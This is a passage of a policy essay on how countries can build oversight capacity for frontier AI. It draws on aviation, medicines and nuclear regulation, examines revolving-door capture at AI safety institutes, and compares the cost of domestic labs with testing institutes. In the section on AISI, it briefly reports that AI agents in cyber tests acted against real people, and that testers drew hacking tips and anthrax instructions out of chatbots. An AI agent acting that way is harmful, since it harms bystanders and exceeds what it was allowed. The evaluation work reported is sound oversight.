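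EASA then did its own review of the plane. EASA (2020) says the work took about 20 experts about 20 months, or up to 33 person-years. They flew their own tests, used simulators, and audited both Boeing and the company that supplied the flight control computer. They looked well beyond MCAS and found a wiring fault that could have moved the same part of the tail without a command from the pilots. EASA also banned the MAX from a type of high-precision navigation because it was not fully satisfied with tests of sensor failures. It cleared the modified plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's part in checking American aircraft, and that Europe would now act more independently, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

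However, EASA has more expertise than a typical importer's regulator. Europe builds Airbus aircraft, so the agency employs engineers who certify whole airliners. A country with no aircraft industry could ground the MAX but would have struggled to repeat EASA's review. Ethiopia's accident investigators, for example, asked EASA to help them analyse the flight recorders, which were read in Paris. The case therefore gives some support to the argument for hosting an industry.

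### Medicines

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises medicines regulators to use other authorities' work whenever possible. It recommends that they focus their own effort on tasks that no foreign authority can do for them, such as watching for side effects, checking products on the market, and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors. For example, a Kenyan regulator could rely on a European assessment of a clinical trial and use its own staff to check that a warehouse in Mombasa keeps its vaccines cold.

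Singapore's Health Sciences Authority does less of its own review when other agencies have already approved a new drug. It assesses the drug in full if no other agency has approved it, and does a shorter review if one competent agency has. If at least two agencies from a short list of trusted regulators have approved the drug, it mainly checks the application against a foreign agency's full assessment report.

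Poorer countries can get such reports through a WHO procedure that shares assessments with national regulators. For diagnostic tests, 41 national authorities had joined by late 2025, and WHO counted 38 product registrations, which took 71 days on average. The manufacturer decides whether to allow the sharing (WHO 2018). A manufacturer that refuses may wait longer to sell its product, because the country can withhold registration until its own staff have finished their assessment. However, an AI company that refuses to share test results can usually keep selling its product.

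IMDRF (2026), an international forum of medical device regulators, recommends reliance for devices too, because products develop quickly and regulators are short of resources. Both reasons also apply to AI.

### How the United Arab Emirates built a nuclear regulator

The United Arab Emirates had no reactor industry when it set up its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation in September 2009. Three months later it chose a South Korean-led group to build four reactors at a site now called Barakah. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2011 review, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates*, describes how the regulator found its staff. Within two years the regulator had 128 people, including specialists of 22 nationalities. Most of the senior staff came from countries with long-established nuclear regulators. Most of the Emiratis were science graduates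 with no relevant experience, and each had a mentor.

The table adds later figures from Emirates 24/7, Rasheed's *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*, and Aletihad (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Date | Staff | Emirati share | Foreign staff, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 128 | 53% | 60 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 82 |
| About 2025 | 254 | 76% | 61 |
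| Early 2026 | 245 | 79% | 51 |

The United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator employed more foreigners in 2018, shortly before it licensed the country's first reactor, than in 2011. The Emirati share of its staff still rose because it hired citizens even faster, and the number of foreigners fell only later. The country also paid for 166 students to train at home and abroad. They then had to work for five years at either the regulator or the company that would own the plant, which offered comparable terms. A government that competes with AI labs for staff has no such arrangement.

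Even with these people, FANR needed contractors to review the application to build the first two reactors. The contractors supplied about 18 person-years, half the total effort, while FANR's own staff checked their work and took responsibility for the final reports.

FANR also saved work by using the Korean regulator's assessment of two reactors of the same design in South Korea. It divided the builder's safety report into sections and sorted them. It could adopt the Korean review of a section if all of these conditions held:

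- The application contained enough information to judge the section.
- Korean requirements were consistent with Emirati ones and met them.
- The Korean regulator had clearly explained the technical basis of its review.
- Neither the design nor the way of operating it had changed in a way that mattered for safety.

FANR reviewed a section independently if it failed any of these conditions, involved important new technology, or contributed a lot to the plant's overall risk. New research findings or local conditions could also require an independent review. At Barakah, the local conditions included sandstorms, warmer cooling water and a different grid frequency. FANR independently reviewed about 40 percent of the sections.

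The IAEA team thought the arrangement worked well but called the high proportion of foreign staff a vulnerability. It had also seen a case in which the Korean regulator appeared to be doing work for the plant's owner, a possible conflict of interest. One of the team's thirteen experts worked for the Korean regulator, which makes the team's praise for the cooperation a little less persuasive but strengthens its warning about the conflict of interest.

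FANR had staff and the legal power to enter a site at any time, demand information that suppliers considered a trade secret, and refuse a licence. Between 2015 and February 2020, when it licensed the first unit to operate, it reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. A later factsheet from the plant's owner, ENEC, reports over 310 inspections, some of them in South Korea and the United States. Commercial operation was originally planned for May 2017, so FANR evidently did not approve the plant just to keep to the timetable. But the delay does not prove that FANR was independent, because the operator may not have been ready either.

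### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference with AI is that evaluators have much less time. EASA and the FAA had almost five years to examine the 737 MAX and still missed the danger. AISI had an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. A review as thorough as EASA's second look at the MAX would take the whole safety unit of the EU's AI Office about ten months, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which compares AI testing with clinical research and aviation, calls testing before release a moving target for this reason.

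The same paper points out that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about how to judge a drug trial or an aircraft. FANR could base its rules on the IAEA's safety standards and on American guidance. AI has few comparable standards or guidance documents, so one country's results are hard for another to reuse. Singapore and South Korea, for example, got very different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

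To rely on a foreign regulator's review, a country also needs a report of what the regulator found. The Korean regulator gave FANR its full safety evaluations and answered questions about them. There may be no such report for American AI models, since officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports. An importing country might know that the American government had tested a model without learning the results.

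Formal agreements between countries don't solve this problem by themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses whether countries can cooperate on AI across borders. One of its criteria is whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international arrangement in which such bodies recognise one another's work. But these arrangements cover laboratories and certifiers of all kinds, so a country could meet the criterion without having any AI test results to share.

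Borders matter less for software than for aircraft, but how much less depends on the model. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and customs checks will not detect it. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so it may be easier to stop than a fleet of planes. Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer after the American order in June. A government with power over the company's local business could demand the same for its own territory, though an attacker abroad could still use the model against that country.

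*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper about companies' internal use of new models, raises a further objection. It left aviation and nuclear power out of its main comparisons because harm from test flights and test reactors is usually more local. It preferred toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, which can spread widely and are hard to clean up. That is a good reason not to treat a model that helps hackers as if it were an airliner. It matters less for a hospital model that gets drug doses wrong, since the harm is limited to the places that use the model.

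A small country that buys a few thousand AI subscriptions also has less bargaining power than the United Arab Emirates had when it was buying four reactors, and it can't expect the same attention from its supplier. The Korean builder could not complete the reactor sale without FANR's approval.

### What AI overseers can still copy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars who write about domestic AI safety rules are fairly optimistic about borrowing from the nuclear industry. One proposal would require developers to show that their risks stay below a set limit, and another would require reports of accidents and near misses. An importing country would find the reporting rule much easier to adopt, because its own hospitals and grid operators can supply the reports, whereas only the developer can show how it trained a model.

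FANR's way of sorting its work is probably the most useful thing to copy. Suppose a ministry has a British report on the hacking abilities of a model it wants to use. The ministry could adopt the findings if the testers explained their methods and judged danger by the same standard it uses, and if the version on sale has the same training and safeguards as the one they tested. The ministry would itself examine the model's drug advice in Kiswahili, as FANR examined the effect of sandstorms.

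Many foreign reports would fail the last condition because companies update their models often. The ministry could require the company to announce every significant change, and could then rerun a small sample of the British tests. If the results were close to the old ones, it could keep using the report with reasonable confidence; otherwise it would have to treat the model as new. This would catch large changes but could miss a rare and dangerous fault.

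The MAX case shows why an importing country should ask the developer directly what is new. European engineers closely examined the features on their list, but MCAS was not prominent on it. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers. A country without such a law could require the same documents in its contracts, at least for models that public hospitals buy.

WHO's advice to keep watching a product after approval suits AI, because a model can change after it goes on sale and a short test will miss problems. A health ministry can notice that two hospitals have reported the same dosing error without employing former lab engineers, as long as someone collects the reports. It also needs the power to suspend the model while others find the cause.

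After a model is suspended, someone must eventually decide whether it is safe to use again. EASA could make that decision for the 737 MAX because it had kept enough engineers to stop relying on the FAA. Small countries can share such a team, as they already do in aviation. Malta doesn't need twenty MAX experts of its own because EASA works for the whole EU.

The United Arab Emirates also shows that a country can hire expertise it has never had at home. Its nuclear regulator hired about 60 foreigners in two years, whereas the AI Office's rules exclude most people who are not EU citizens. But the Emirates had more than ten years between founding the regulator and licensing a reactor to operate, and reactor designs change slowly enough that foreign experts' knowledge stays useful while they teach graduates. An AI testing body could train local staff in the same way to design tests and judge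 evidence, but it would have to keep hiring people for elicitation.

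## Do overseers who come from the labs favour the labs?

Regulatory capture contributed to the failures over the Boeing 737 MAX, and a government that hires its AI testers from frontier labs could run a similar risk. There is little public evidence so far that former lab staff are lenient towards the labs. Britain's AISI, whose leaders have included lab veterans, regularly reports serious flaws in the labs' models. But an institute that needs a lab's consent to test, or a government that wants the lab's investment, has a reason to be lenient even if none of its staff have worked at a lab.

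### Five sources of bias

The simplest reason for an overseer to favour a lab is money. Lab employees often receive part of their pay in shares, and a tester who still owns some will lose money if a damaging report lowers the company's value. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, giving up shares that would have become his two months later. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

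The hope of a later job at a lab can influence someone who owns no shares and has never worked at one. An AISI evaluator knows that a lab might pay five times as much and that only a few companies do this kind of work, and may not want to be remembered there for a hostile report.

Habits of thought are harder to notice because they feel like common sense to the people who have them. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from DeepMind to AISI, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that safety teams inside AI companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. An overseer with the same background might check whether a lab had applied its usual method properly without asking whether a different method would be safer. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) raises a similar concern about the leaders of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices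 financial markets.

However, people from labs do not necessarily think well of them. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. An overseer who shared this view would be unlikely to treat the labs leniently, but might spend too little time on smaller harms such as wrong drug doses.

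Dependence on companies for access affects the whole institute. AISI has no legal right to access closed models before their release, so a company that dislikes AISI's last report can send the next model late or not at all.

The ministers above the overseers also have an economic reason to favour the labs. Before the Australian prime minister and other ministers met Anthropic's chief executive in April 2026, officials prepared a brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). Its first listed aim is to encourage the company's investment and operations in Australia. Britain's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covers the use of its Claude models in public services and support for British start-ups, as well as its security research with AISI. A minister who wants Claude in public services and help for start-ups may not welcome bad news from the security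 research. The Australian brief shows that this pressure also affects countries that only hope to attract a lab.

### What happened at other regulators

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found clear signs that US patent examiners favoured the law firms that later hired them. They studied just over a million applications, which the patent office assigns more or less at random to examiners within each technical field. Examiners who later joined firms that file applications for inventors had granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers than to other firms. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for some examiners being more generous and some firms filing stronger applications.

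To test whether examiners simply admired the work of the firms they later joined, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms in the same postal district as the examiner's future employer. Grant rates for those firms were 6.2 to 11 percent higher, which suggests that examiners were trying to please any firm that might offer them a job where they wanted to live. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

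deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. If they had been currying favour, their cases should have ended gently. Instead, lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher. A move from the middle of the researchers' scale of specialisation to the 75th percentile went with 28 percent higher damages. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also somewhat more likely.

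On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, near the agency's senior officials, or when they went to firms with many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues also examined lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, the closest parallel to a lab engineer joining AISI. In this smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs, they found no systematic difference between these lawyers' results and those of other SEC lawyers.

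*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. The firms also reduced their debt relative to their size. Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators took fewer actions or imposed smaller fines in the two years before or after the hire. They concluded that firms mostly wanted help managing risk. But their data covered only public enforcement, so it would miss cases where a regulator quietly dropped an inquiry.

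### Why the results differ

The next employer's needs explain some of the difference. A firm that fights the SEC in court wants skilled litigators, and a government lawyer shows that skill by winning. A patent law firm wants its applications granted, so being strict does less to help an examiner get hired there.

Patent examiners also face less scrutiny than SEC lawyers. They decide largely alone, because their busy supervisors tend to approve whatever they submit, while SEC lawyers pursue civil cases in court under their own names, against opponents who will contest every weakness.

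The studies also measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms. deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with one another, so a lawyer who was tough on average could still have spared a future employer's clients. They also saw only cases the SEC had decided to bring, which Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, criticised in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

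AI testing partly resembles both jobs. An evaluator who breaks through a model's safeguards shows a skill that labs will pay for, much as a tough SEC lawyer does. But a manager who decides whether a flaw is serious enough to publish is using private judgement, like a patent examiner. The temptation may also be greater in AI, because the pay gap between AISI and the labs is much larger than the one in patents, where an examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000 and a new attorney up to $160,000. But the labs compete with one another, so a harsh report on an OpenAI model won't necessarily hurt an evaluator's chances at Anthropic.

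### Who has moved from government to the labs

Four well-known people have gone from government to a frontier lab since 2025.

| Person | Government role | Lab role |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Part-time senior adviser, Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | AI adviser at the White House | Leader of a strategy and policy team, OpenAI |
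| Matt Clifford | Chair of a British public research agency and former AI adviser to the prime minister | Global lobbying role, Anthropic |

Kelly's case is the most closely tied to model testing. As director, she reached the agreements that let her institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* gives her present title. An agreement to government testing does not obviously favour the company being tested, and there is no public evidence that her later job influenced her work.

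None of the four was known for testing models, and the labs seem to have wanted people who understand government. Clifford took a lobbying job, and Ball said he would work on OpenAI's policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). deHaan and colleagues expected officials to be lenient when companies hire for influence and strict when companies hire for technical skill. By that reasoning, the public should worry more about senior policy officials than about evaluators. But an engineer who leaves AISI for a lab may not attract the press coverage that a former prime minister does.

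The known job moves by evaluators look less worrying. Irving left AISI to start a nonprofit, and several others moved between AISI and the EU's AI Office.

Companies can also influence policy without hiring officials. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments take up, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine information management. Seven thought that companies' status could sway officials. These numbers show what the experts worried about in 2024 and do not measure how well any method worked.

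*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) later looked for such methods in news articles. It identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good source on lobbying but would seldom reveal that a tester had softened a report.

### Has AISI gone easy on the labs?

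AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, The Star reported in May 2026. Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT model. The agents that acted against real people during AISI's cyber tests ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Disclosing the incident embarrassed AISI and two companies whose cooperation it needs, so the disclosure is good evidence against capture.

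Reports that a model is powerful are weaker evidence that overseers don't favour the labs. When AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a long network attack, it warned the public but also confirmed Anthropic's claim to have built an exceptional model. A lab has much less to gain from a report that its safeguards failed within hours.

AISI may still be softer on the labs than it appears. According to The Star, it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, although the UK government founded it partly to provide "publicly accountable evaluations". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the published flaws are the worst ones. A hospital also can't work out which model to avoid from a statement that every leading model has gaps, so such a statement is unlikely to lose any one company a sale.

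The government's response to losing access was mild too. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told City AM that the institute continued to work closely with the company. A government with a legal right to the model might have complained. But ministers may also have been avoiding a public quarrel with Washington, which played a part in the restrictions.

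Some secrecy is meant to prevent harm, not to please companies. In one test, AISI's staff got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and publishing their method would have helped anyone who wanted to do the same. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot. AISI also gives companies its results so that they can fix the flaws.

A company can limit what the public reads even when the evaluator is independent. METR wrote a report in October 2026 on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the public version leaves out material the company considers commercially sensitive. Anthropic declined to give the full text to a House of Commons committee, whose chair asked again, this time for a confidential copy, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic has said it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and considers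 them serious, so the redactions did not hide the main criticism, but they do prevent Parliament from checking all the evidence behind it.

A fairer test of AISI would compare its reports on closed models with those on open-weight models, which it can examine without anyone's consent. If it described similar flaws more gently in closed models, its dependence on the labs for access would be a likely reason. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

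### What the rules require

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) sets out the terms on which Hogarth chairs Britain's AISI. When he took charge of the taskforce in June 2023, he owned stakes in four companies within its scope (Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI). He disposed of three and arranged to gain nothing personally from the fourth. The terms set the sale price at the June 2023 value so that he could not profit from later events. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving his financial interests and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses. He remains a partner at an investment firm but takes no part in its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope.

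These terms apply only to Hogarth. AISI does not appear to have published similar ones for its technical staff.

Other British rules cover people who leave government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) set conditions for Sunak's job at Anthropic. He could take the job, but for two years after leaving office he could not lobby the British government for the company, advise the company on British government contracts or contact the government on its behalf. About ten months of that period remained.

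Clifford's case shows where such conditions can fail. He planned to join Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. Officials learned of the plan on 31 July 2026 and agreed safeguards in August, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Under these safeguards, Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. His new job became public on 2 September, members of parliament objected, and four days later he decided to resign from ARIA. The chair of the science committee had pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI. An ARIA chair who had to withdraw whenever AI came up could not have done the job properly.

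In the United States, section 208 of the federal criminal code generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. The rule covers CAISI's staff, and the centre seems to have published no further rules for its evaluators. Limits on officials' later jobs can be narrow. A senior official who leaves the SEC cannot personally represent clients before the agency for a year, but can still advise them behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted.

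The EU's Staff Regulations bar officials from dealing with matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, officials must report any new work, and the European Commission can forbid a job that is related to their recent duties and conflicts with its interests. Senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues in their first year out. As written, these rules give the Commission more control over its former staff than Britain had over Sunak.

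### What the remedies cost in recruits

Strict rules can drive away the people a government most wants to hire. The table gives a rough judgement of each remedy.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Cost in recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | Financial interest in a former employer | High for people with large holdings |
| Recusal from a former employer's models | Financial interest and personal loyalty | Low, but wastes some of their knowledge |
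| Ban on lobbying former colleagues | Hopes of a later job, slightly | Low for engineers |
| Ban on working for a lab | Hopes of a later job | Very high |
| Fixed publication rules | Dependence on access | None, though labs may share less |
| Mix of lab and other staff | Habits of thought | Low |

Anthropic's value rose about 225-fold between early 2023 and the $900 billion expected in May 2026. Ignoring dilution, someone who sold $50,000 of shares in early 2023 would have missed out on more than $11 million. Hogarth, already a successful investor, called his sale "expensive", and a young engineer may refuse to make the same sacrifice. A blind trust would not solve the problem if it held only one company's shares, because the engineer would know what was in it. A government could instead let recruits keep their shares and bar them from their former employer's models until they had sold.

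Such a bar would waste some expertise, because an engineer from Anthropic knows which questions to ask about Anthropic's safety argument and would be less useful on Google's. The institute could let the engineer suggest questions but leave the findings to colleagues.

Barring officials from later taking jobs at the labs would be the most direct way to prevent the kind of favouritism found at the patent office. Yet Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results alone do not justify a ban, because it could deter talented people from joining and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why governments might still consider one. An official can favour a future employer without any agreement between them, so an anti-corruption investigator may have nothing to find. A long ban would be especially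 harmful in AI, because an engineer's knowledge of the newest models can go out of date within a year. Few people would accept a "tour of duty" at AISI if they could not return to their profession afterwards.

A shorter, paid ban would be more realistic. If 20 of AISI's technical staff left for labs in a year, paying each of them for six months at the top salary of £145,000 a year would cost about £1.5 million, or 2 percent of the institute's budget. The ban would put some time between an evaluator's last report on a company and their first day of work there, though lab salaries would still be tempting.

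Publication rules do not deter recruits and might attract researchers who want credit for their work. The institute would decide before each test what to publish and when. The company would have a fixed time to point out errors and dangerous details, but no say over the conclusions. A company that shares its models voluntarily could refuse these terms, so the rules would work best where the law guarantees access. Private evaluators face similar problems, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes one company's approach.

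An institute can guard against habits of thought by putting former lab staff on the same team as people from universities, security agencies and hospitals. AISI already draws on universities and security agencies. The mix matters most at the top, where a few people decide which risks to study. Excluding lab veterans would be a mistake, because they are often the best judges of a developer's safety argument. The Commerce Department may have lost a good judge of such arguments when it dropped Collin Burns after four days.

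None of these measures deals with a government's wish for investment. The department that signed Britain's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic also ran AISI. A government could give its testers a separate budget and have them report to parliament instead of to ministers who are courting the labs. This might make some jobs less attractive, since Irving joined AISI partly because its researchers worked so close to policy.

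## Is a domestic lab a good way to obtain oversight capacity?

A frontier lab is a very expensive way to get better oversight. A government could fund a testing institute the size of Britain's AISI for less than a thousandth of what a new lab might cost. The case for building a lab must therefore rest mainly on economic growth and national security, with oversight as a by-product.

A government that wants to oversee AI better has four main options. It can build a frontier lab (probably with other countries), attract a foreign lab's research office, fund an institute that pays its staff well, or share an institute with allies.

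### A year of AISI and a year of a lab

DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million (about $89 million) on AISI in the 2025–26 financial year. Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to a draft share prospectus reported by Reuters and cited in Dina (2026), *We must pay Google the difference*. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which drew on audited accounts.

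A new lab might cost more, because it would have to catch up. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimated that a group of democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years.

| | Spending in a year | Multiple of AISI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 | $89 million | 1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $12.65 billion | 142 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | 382 |
| Leicht's proposed lab, yearly average | $125 billion | About 1,400 |

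Anthropic spent the equivalent of AISI's annual budget about every two and a half days.

The comparison is incomplete because a lab also earns money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of only $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That loss was about 16 times AISI's budget for the same six months. A new public lab would have few customers at first, but Leicht expects the governments that paid for it to own it, and they could later sell some of their shares. The lab might also give a country's companies and armed forces a model that no foreign government could switch off, which AISI does not provide.

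However, these benefits have little to do with oversight. Four years of AISI cost about $356 million, or 0.07 percent of Leicht's $500 billion. If a new lab gave the government as much expertise as AISI does, the ministry should add only about $356 million to its estimate of the lab's value. An amount that small would almost never change whether the lab was worth building.

| Option | Yearly cost | Who gains the expertise | What the government can examine |
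|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier lab | About $125 billion | Mostly the lab | The lab's own models, but not imported ones |
| Foreign lab's office | Any subsidy or tax break | The company, until staff leave | Whatever the company and its home government allow |
| National institute | $89 million at AISI's size | The government | Open-weight models, and closed ones by consent or by law |
| Institute shared by 18 countries | About $5 million each | All the members | The same, with more bargaining power |

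### The case for a joint frontier lab

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without a frontier lab must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese models, the United States or China can cut off their access or copy their data. If they hold back, their economies and armies fall behind. The paper proposes that these countries pool their computers, researchers and data, much as European countries pooled resources to build Airbus.

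They project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. These figures are much lower than Leicht's, but each covers a single run or cluster, and the one for training leaves out staff. Leicht tried to price everything a lab would need over four years, including $275–300 billion for chips and data centres, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for electricity subsidies and other payments to keep voters' support. He admits that his numbers might be off by a lot, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

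Even $125 billion a year is modest next to American spending. Brookings reports that five American technology companies expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. Abecassis and colleagues accept that their partnership could not soon match that. They hope to compensate with new methods and better recruitment, and point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is a weak guide to who would join, because it includes people who moved to California years ago, and citation counts are weak evidence of the ability to run a large training job.

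The argument most relevant to oversight is in *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz (who also co-wrote the blueprint) and Andersson Lipcsey. They argue that being able to use a model does nothing to make it safe, because safety depends on decisions made during training, such as whether to reward honesty. A country that only buys models has no say in these decisions, but a member of a joint lab would.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are right that outside testers become involved late, but a joint lab would control only its own training. If a hospital in Stockholm went on using an American model, the joint lab's work would not make that model more honest. The lab would help directly only if its models were good enough to replace imported ones, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has only about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States. They also concede that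 a partnership would not put safety first by default.

A joint lab could even weaken the institutes meant to oversee it. Leicht budgets about $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, mostly from existing labs. Each would get $3.3 million a year, 17 times AISI's top salary for ordinary staff, which might lead many of the best evaluators to leave for the lab. Governments would also own the company they were regulating, and an unfavourable safety report could cost their treasuries billions. Leicht's plan still gives each member country a team of AI specialists like the taskforce that became AISI, so governments would be paying for that expertise as well as for the lab.

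The lab wouldn't quickly free its members from American control either. Leicht thinks the lab would need about three million advanced American chips and, at first, American AI agents to write its code. The US government could block both. He suggests that members threaten to withhold the machines that chipmakers need, but calls this "a highly risky bet".

Leicht doubts that any of this will happen. In a June interview with Reed (2026), he said that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price. By that reckoning, the price is now around $600 billion. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. For oversight, at least, governments have much cheaper options.

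### What a lab behind the frontier adds

Many countries have tried to build their own AI for less. According to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models.

Leicht sees little strategic value in a domestic lab that stays behind the frontier. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a weaker domestic model is a poor substitute, and if it doesn't, a country is better off importing them. Merchant uses the same argument against a proposal for Australia to spend up to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories".

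The argument is weaker for oversight, because engineers like Mistral's can learn to judge a developer's safety argument without working at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues also say their project would give its members useful skills and data even if it never reached the frontier.

But a government can buy experience in training models for much less than a domestic lab would cost. An institute could train its own modest models on a public supercomputer, with no product to sell and no need to catch up with anyone. Leicht says that the final training run of a Chinese model in 2025 may have cost only a few million dollars, although the experiments before it cost far more. A few such projects would probably teach evaluators much of what they could learn at a lagging lab, though not how a company behaves when a release is late.

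A lagging national champion can also distort a government's judgement. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that politicians may protect such a company by imposing extra rules on foreign products or requiring public bodies to buy from it. Testers might then face pressure to find faults in imported models and overlook those in the local one.

Requiring public bodies to buy the local product wouldn't close the gap. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm calculated in June 2026 that if three large European governments together paid Mistral $3 billion a year, that would equal only 6 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

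The UK government has chosen a smaller form of support by launching a £500 million fund to invest in British AI companies, starting with an infrastructure firm called Callosum. The fund may be a good investment, but it is far too small to build a frontier lab. The same money would pay for AISI for more than eight years at its current annual budget of £60 million.

### A foreign lab's office

Attracting a foreign lab's research office costs a government much less than building a lab, because the company pays the staff. American labs have been expanding in Europe. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it planned to enlarge its London office, which then had over 100 staff, and Anthropic announced new offices in Paris and Munich later that year.

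Only offices that do research add much to the supply of potential evaluators, and researchers can leave quickly. OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind to set up its Zurich office at the end of 2024. By the following summer, all three had left for Meta.

If a city gains an office with 100 researchers and one in fifty moves to AISI each year, AISI gains two recruits a year, some of whom it might have hired anyway. If the government paid the company a £10 million subsidy to come, that money could instead have employed about 53 people for a year at AISI's top pay rate, including pensions. The benefit to oversight is a reason to welcome an office, but it doesn't justify a large subsidy.

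A foreign lab's local office also gives the host country expertise but little legal leverage. The American export ban in June covered Anthropic's foreign employees wherever they were, so a British researcher at the company in London would have lost access to Mythos 5 just as AISI did.

Chatham House, a British think tank, calls the UK's failure to keep DeepMind "a major strategic loss". Google bought the company in 2014 for more than $500 million. A British-owned DeepMind would have been fully subject to British law. But it might never have reached the frontier without Google's money and computers, and Parliament still hasn't passed a law that would make it share its models. Chatham House recommends that governments take powers to block foreign purchases of important AI companies. These powers would cost little, but they would only help countries that have such a company to protect.

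### Trading other assets for access

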